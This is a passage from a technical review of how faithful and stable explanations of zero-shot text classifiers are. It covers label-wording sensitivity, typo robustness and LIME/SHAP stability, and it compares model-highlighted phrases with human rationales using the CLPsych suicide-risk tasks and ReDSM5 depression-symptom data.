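| Voice-assistant intents | 68.4% | 77.6% |

Using labelled topic examples to choose among training runs narrowed the Yahoo range to 44.2–51.7%. But this requires the labelled data that zero-shot classification is supposed to make unnecessary.

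A single model's accuracy also varied widely between datasets, and BERT with no entailment training was often just as good. Ma and colleagues worried that the entailment models relied on shallow associations between words, so they tested the models on texts with the words shuffled. On Yahoo topics, the accuracy of one entailment model rose by 1.6 points, although about 45% of its labels changed. Similar accuracy before and after a change therefore doesn't show that the labels are stable, so a test of stability has to compare them text by text.

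Shortcuts are now much less of a concern for the larger models. HANS uses sentence pairs to test whether a model treats shared words as a sign of entailment, and random guessing scores 50%. Ma and colleagues' BERT scored 53%. Three methods of removing the bias raised this to 65–67%, but mostly didn't improve the zero-shot labels. In Delaunay's audit, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) scored 66%, while the four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters scored 89–94%.

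Sensitivity to the wording of labels has been a persistent problem, at least in smaller models:

- *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning* (2024) found that changing the verb in the hypothesis moved average F1 by about 20 points in either direction. The four entailment models it tested did best with three different wordings.
- *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) tried 14 prompt wordings with the language model RoBERTa. The standard deviation of accuracy was between 4 and 19 points, depending on the dataset and model size. Training on a few descriptions of the labels reduced it in every case.
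- *EpiLens* (2026) classified epidemiology papers with an entailment model. Replacing the label names with one-sentence definitions lowered its scores on most tasks.

These figures are changes in accuracy or F1, so the share of individual labels that changed may well be higher.

Delaunay also measured label changes directly. For the smallest model and a question with three options (two of them merged for HANS), this is the share of labels that changed:

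| Change to the input | e-SNLI | HANS | Triage notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 5% of content words | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Typos in 10% | 9% | 12% | 4% |
| Typos in 20% | 17% | 27% | 3% |
| An irrelevant sentence added | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Lower case, no punctuation | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Larger models changed fewer labels when typos were added. At the 20% level on e-SNLI, three models with 4 or 9 billion parameters changed between 5% and 8% of their labels. The zero for HANS is probably because 5% of the words in such short sentences often rounds down to none. For tweets, a fixed number of typos is safer than a percentage. Delaunay's typos also never altered words like "not" and "never", which is worth copying because a typo in a negation can change the correct label.

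A model's label for the same text can change with the rest of the request. When Delaunay sent a yes/no question in the same request as the three-way question, the smallest model changed 8% to 15% of its yes/no answers, depending on the dataset. The 4-billion-parameter model from the same company changed about 0.1%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because two larger models from another company changed 9% and 17% of theirs.

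The order of the questions mattered more. These models process a request from start to finish, so an earlier question can influence the answer to a later one. On a subset of 450 inputs, the smallest model changed 22.4% of its yes/no answers when the yes/no question came second and 0.9% when it came first. Adding an unrelated question, "Is the text written in English?", had little effect on any of the four models tested.

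Shuffling the answer options changed 11.1% of the smallest model's three-way answers and 2.9% of the 4-billion-parameter model's, but less than 1% of the answers from two 9-billion-parameter models. STEP compares each phrase's label with the whole text's label, so a program should send each phrase in its own request, with the same question and the same order of options as for the whole text. If the order differed, a phrase could drop out of the explanation for that reason alone.

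### How stable LIME and SHAP explanations are

The Alberta group reported no stability test for STEP or ngramex. The closest evidence comes from LIME and SHAP, which score single words.

Part of LIME's instability comes from its own sampling, a problem that earlier work on text had already identified, according to *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025). Delaunay's results give an idea of the size of the effect. They compare rankings based on smaller samples with a ranking based on 1,024 altered versions of the same input. For the three-way question, the Spearman correlations were:

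| Altered versions scored | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 512 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

These averages cover only ten inputs, but the text and the model were the same throughout. A test of LIME under typos therefore needs a baseline in which only the random seed changes. Otherwise, differences caused by the seed will look like effects of the typos.

Burger and colleagues measured how far changes to the text could alter LIME's explanations. Their program replaced words with similar ones, kept the predicted label the same, and searched for the replacements that changed the explanation most. They used tweets averaging 11 words and descriptions of symptoms averaging 29, which makes this unusually relevant to the depression tweets, although the classifier was a supervised one. The table shows how often the search reduced the similarity of the explanations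 to 50%, with and without partial credit for synonyms:

| Measure | Tweets | Tweets, with synonym credit | Symptoms | Symptoms, with synonym credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Word overlap | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

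The method looks very unstable when measured by word overlap, but fairly robust by another measure. Most of the apparent instability came from counting a synonym as a different word. Anyone testing STEP with paraphrases would have the same problem.

Burger and colleagues conclude that Kendall's tau is too sensitive to be useful, but their printed formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. Moving the first word to the end would make every position differ. The usual Kendall's tau counts pairs of items whose order has reversed, so this change would affect it much less.

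The synonym credit is also somewhat generous. It is based on the similarity of word vectors, and Burger and colleagues acknowledge that even "good" and "frog" would probably get some. On the other hand, the search is designed to find the worst case, and some of its texts are no longer good paraphrases, such as one containing "over-the-counter agony relievers". Ordinary rewording would probably change LIME's explanations less often.

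The evidence on SHAP is less direct. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the SHAP values of different film reviews with the same label, using cosine similarity, first for the original texts and then for paraphrases. But two positive reviews usually contain different words, so there is no reason to expect their SHAP values to match even before paraphrasing. A direct test would compare each review's explanation with that of its own paraphrase.

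### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

An unstable explanation can still be a good one. In "Can't sleep. Awake at 3 am.", the two sentences scored 0.943 and 0.881 on their own. A typo that lowered the first score to 0.87 would make the second sentence the top phrase, although both would still support the label. Comparing the top two phrases as a set would show no change.

Treating a stable explanation as correct is a more serious mistake, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time. Single-word removal has no random step, so it always gives the same ranking for the same text and model. But it missed some of the code words Delaunay planted when either of two words was enough to produce the label. KernelSHAP found them all, even though its rankings depend on sampling.

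STEP is stable partly because it scores each phrase without its context. For example, a good classifier would label the tweet "Nobody could say I sleep badly, but I've been up since 3 every night this week" as "disturbed sleep" because of the second half. But STEP scores "sleep badly" by itself, so the phrase gets the same high score however one rewords or misspells the rest of the tweet, and STEP could rank it first every time. Only a removal test would reveal this mistake.

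## Comparing the phrases with those people choose

A phrase can pass the removal and stability tests and still look pointless to a reader. Anyone who plans to show explanations to clinicians therefore also needs to test their plausibility by comparing the phrases with those people choose. Human judges also need to check the Explanation Index, as Farruque acknowledged, but the thesis reports no such study.

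The word "emergency" in Delaunay's triage note and the trade-off in Sun and colleagues' study both suggest that agreement with people can't show that an explanation is faithful. The comparison with people should therefore be used alongside a removal test, not instead of one.

### Collecting the phrases

A small study could go like this:

1. Choose some texts and record the classifier's label for each, including labels it got wrong.
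2. Show each text and its label to at least three people, without the model's phrases. Ask them to mark the words that express the label, and allow them to mark nothing.
3. Measure how well the people agree with one another.
4. Combine their marks, for example by keeping the words that most of them marked.
5. Compare the model's phrases with the combined marks. Do the same for random phrases of equal length, and compare each person with the others.

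People should choose their phrases before seeing the model's, because they may otherwise accept a reasonable suggestion. The last comparison in step 5 gives a realistic target, since we can hardly expect a method to match people better than they match one another.

Suppose three people read "It's 3 am, and I am still awake," which has eight words. Ana marks "3 am" and "still awake", Ben marks only "still awake", and Cleo marks "It's 3 am" and "still awake". Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance:

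κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana and Ben agree on six of the eight words, a rate of 0.75. Ana marked half of the words and Ben a quarter, so their chance agreement is ½ × ¼ + ½ × ¾ = 0.50, and their kappa is 0.50. The other two pairs have kappas of 0.75 and 0.33, so the average for the three pairs is 0.53. The words that at least two people marked are "3 am" and "still awake".

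### Precision, recall and the length of the explanation

Precision is the share of the explanation's words that people also marked. Recall is the share of the people's words that the explanation contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For four possible explanations of the tweet, the results are:

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awake | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
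| still awake | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| am still awake | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| The whole tweet | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

"Awake" has perfect precision but low recall, while the whole tweet has perfect recall but low precision. STEP always lists the whole text, so its recall will be perfect on every text unless the evaluation skips the whole text.

F1 doesn't solve the problem here, because it rates the whole tweet as highly as "still awake". People marked half of the words, and an explanation that includes every word will include those. Kappa gives the whole tweet zero. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, chose kappa over F1 for this reason. The choice matters a great deal for short texts, where people often mark a large share of the words.

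Testing the Explanation Index itself would take a different study, because the index scores a whole list of phrases. One could show people STEP's and ngramex's lists for the same tweet, in random order and without naming the methods, and ask which list explains the label better. If people chose the list with the higher index only about half the time, the index would predict their choices no better than chance.

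### Highlights of suicide risk

The largest public comparisons of this kind in mental health come from shared tasks at CLPsych, a workshop on computational linguistics and clinical psychology. In a shared task, teams work on the same data and the organizers score the results. The CLPsych teams look for phrases that support a label people assigned, so the scores measure how well a system finds evidence, not whether the phrases explain a classifier's decision.

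*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which teams received Reddit posts by 125 people. Experts had already rated each person's suicide risk as low, moderate or severe, and the teams had to highlight the phrases that supported the rating. Two graduate students in clinical psychology made the reference highlights after two rounds of training and revision.

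The organizers scored the highlights with BERTScore, which compares tokens by their vectors in context and so gives credit for similar wording. For recall, they took each human highlight, found the team's most similar highlight, and averaged the scores. They also reported a version with a penalty for length, multiplying recall by

w = (words in the human highlights) / (words in the team's highlights)

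whenever the team's highlights were longer in total (they counted tokens, but words work the same way). In the sleep tweet, the whole text has twice as many words as people marked, so its recall would drop from 1.00 to 0.50.

This penalty changed the ranking completely:

| Team | Source of the highlights | Recall | Precision | Recall with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaADS | Mainly sentences that a trained classifier rated as risky | 0.944 | 0.906 | 0.489 |
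| CSIRO | Quotations from Llama 2, 70B | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.701 |
| UZH_CLyp | Quotations from Mistral, 7B | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.742 |
| SCALAR-NITK | Attention weights of a smaller network | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.784 |
| INF@UoS | SHAP values of a trained risk classifier | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.630 |

SophiaADS had the highest recall of all 15 teams, but its highlights must have been about twice as long as the students'. SCALAR-NITK ranked fourth from last on plain recall but first with the penalty. MHNLP and UZH_CLyp both had a recall of 0.910, but the penalty reduced MHNLP's to 0.197, so MHNLP must have highlighted several times as much text as the students did.

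These long highlights hardly showed in the precision scores, which were between 0.888 and 0.917 for every team. Unadjusted BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow, high range, even for texts that have little in common. Exact word matching, as in the sleep tweet, would probably have separated the teams more clearly.

The F1 of 0.96 between the two students' highlights is limited evidence of near-perfect agreement, because it comes from only 13 posts and uses a relaxed version of F1. As the next year's organizers define it, two highlights match if they share even one token, so "awake" fully matches "It's 3 am, and I am still awake".

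### Later shared tasks

The target in the 2025 task was less specific. Teams had to find phrases showing an "adaptive" state of mind, which helps someone meet basic needs such as closeness and independence, or a "maladaptive" one, which hinders this. *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 94 test posts from ten people, with another 343 posts for training.

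The annotators marked only the most telling phrase for each element of a state, such as an emotion or a desire. The organizers therefore ranked teams by recall, because finding a second valid phrase would have lowered a team's precision. They kept the length penalty and rescaled BERTScore to spread the results out, so the scores look much lower than those from 2024, but the two years' scores aren't comparable.

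| Source of the phrases | Recall | Recall with length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best team, uOttawa (Llama 3.3, 70B, with one worked example) | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Baseline, Llama 3.1, 8B, reading one post | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| The same baseline, reading five posts | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| One annotator compared with the other, on 23 posts | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The extra posts raised the baseline's recall but lowered its penalized score, presumably because it quoted more text.

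Half of the 14 teams had clearly higher recall than the annotators had with each other. Tseriotou and colleagues describe agreement between annotators as an upper bound for systems, but it isn't a strict one. A system can list several phrases and get credit for the best match, whereas an annotator had to pick one. That can't be the whole explanation, since uOttawa also stayed ahead after the length penalty. But this doesn't show that uOttawa's system finds evidence better than clinically trained people do, because the annotators' relaxed F1 was only 0.56, so the reference depends heavily on who marked the post.

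In 2026, the CLPsych tasks were to predict the elements of each state, detect changes over time and write summaries. Teams no longer had to extract phrases, but the training data still contained them. Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026), in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, used these phrases as examples in their prompts. With three examples and several models voting, human-marked phrases gave an F1 of 0.366 on their validation posts, compared with 0.332 for whole posts. Their final system had the best score for predicting the elements, 0.442, against 0.247 for the official baseline. The phrases people mark can therefore help a classifier as well as a reader, but these scores don't show which phrases the classifier relied on.

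A separate competition, described in *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does score phrases. It asks teams to rate the suicide risk of Reddit users and return the expressions that support the rating. The data come from 237 users and 2,515 posts. The competition scores expressions by F1 on partly matching tokens. Extra text lowers precision, so no separate length penalty is needed. The expressions count for only a fifth of the final score, so a team could do well overall with poor ones. The organizers report high agreement on risk levels (0.84) and psychological factors (0.79), but give no figure for the expressions.

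### Sentences marked for depression symptoms

*ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025) is closer to the task STEP was designed for, because its labels are the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. It contains 1,484 Reddit posts in which a licensed psychologist marked sentences that supported or contradicted a symptom and wrote a short reason for each decision. Depressed mood (328 cases) and worthlessness (311) are the most common symptoms, while there are only 102 cases of sleep problems and 35 of changes in movement.

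The marks cover whole sentences, so they can show whether STEP's top phrase comes from the right sentence, but not whether "still awake" is a better choice than "am still awake". The posts average 295 words, so a random short phrase would fall inside a marked 15-word sentence about 5% of the time, and STEP would have to do much better than that.

The sentences marked as not showing a symptom are also useful. STEP scores phrases without their context, so it may well pick a phrase from a sentence that denies the symptom, and these annotations would show how often it does. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) counts 427 such sentences among 2,058 annotations. *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026) found more than one symptom in only 47 of 1,896 sentences, which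 suits a method that explains one label at a time. That paper also supplies the rest of the post as context, partly because the evidence can be spread over nearby sentences.

ReDSM5 has two weaknesses as a standard for human judgement. Only one psychologist marked the final version, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. The psychologist also saw highlighted labels from an earlier dataset, *DepreSym* (2023), whose candidate sentences came from search systems. Those labels were only suggestions, but they may have drawn the psychologist's attention to some sentences over others.

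Bao and colleagues published scores for predicting symptoms and writing reasons, but not for highlighting. They trained several models to predict a post's symptoms, and the best reached a micro-F1 of 0.54. They also asked Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, to write reasons like the psychologist's. Its reasons had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the psychologist's, but without a baseline it's hard to tell how much of the similarity comes from discussing the same symptom.

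### Why people mark different words

People can choose the same label for different reasons, so low agreement doesn't have to mean that someone was careless. *LITEX* (2025) examines such cases using 1,002 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each with three written explanations and highlighted words. An annotator sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, sentence structure and everyday facts. A second annotator agreed closely on a separate sample (κ = 0.86).

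The explanations used more than one kind of reasoning for 61% of the pairs. They did so for 78% of pairs in which the first sentence implied the second, 57% of contradictions and 48% of neutral pairs.

People can also highlight the same words for different reasons. In one example, two people highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to justify the same label. One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. In another example, people highlighted different words but gave essentially the same explanation. Highlights were longest for explanations based on sentence structure and short for those based on background knowledge.

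The sleep tweet could easily produce the same kind of disagreement. Ben may think "still" implies a failed attempt to sleep, whereas Ana thinks being awake is a problem only because of the hour. Combining their marks by majority vote hides this difference. It is better to keep each person's marks, ask for a one-sentence reason, and report the model's agreement with each person as well as with the majority. If the evaluation counts only the best match, random phrases must also be scored by their best match.

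### Asking a language model to quote its evidence

One can also ask a language model to label a text and quote the words that support the label, instead of scoring phrases. Brandl and Eberle compared these quotations with human highlights and the results of attribution methods on the same texts. They used four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and three tasks: sentiment in film reviews, signs of forced labor in news articles, and evidence about climate claims.

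On English film reviews, agreement between the quotations and the human highlights was mostly moderate, with a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6. It fell to just over 0.3 for Mistral in Danish and Italian and for Gemma in Danish. Agreement depended strongly on text length and task difficulty. People also found the harder tasks difficult, and the three annotators of the climate evidence had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another.

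Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness by changing the input and found that the quotations contained words that mattered to the model's decision. The attribution methods tended to emphasize structural and formatting tokens instead. Such an explanation would make little sense to a reader, but a language model may depend on those tokens to process its input, so this doesn't prove that the attributions were wrong.

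For sentiment and forced labor, the models had to quote evidence only when their label was correct. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but it leaves out incorrect labels, which developers most need explained. The models are also small by current standards, so newer ones may well agree with people more closely.

A quotation can also contain words that aren't in the text. In the 2024 shared task, some models invented phrases or corrected the writer's typos, so most teams matched the output back to the original post. Two teams used a formal grammar to restrict what the model could write. Searching the post for the exact quotation catches the same errors, though it may reject a phrase that differs only in punctuation.

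Embedding models and entailment classifiers don't generate text, so they can't quote the phrases behind a label. If a separate language model is asked to justify a label from BART, its answer shows which phrases that language model associates with the label. The language model can be treated as one more annotator in the comparison, but finding out which phrases BART relied on still requires removing them from the input and measuring how BART's output changes.
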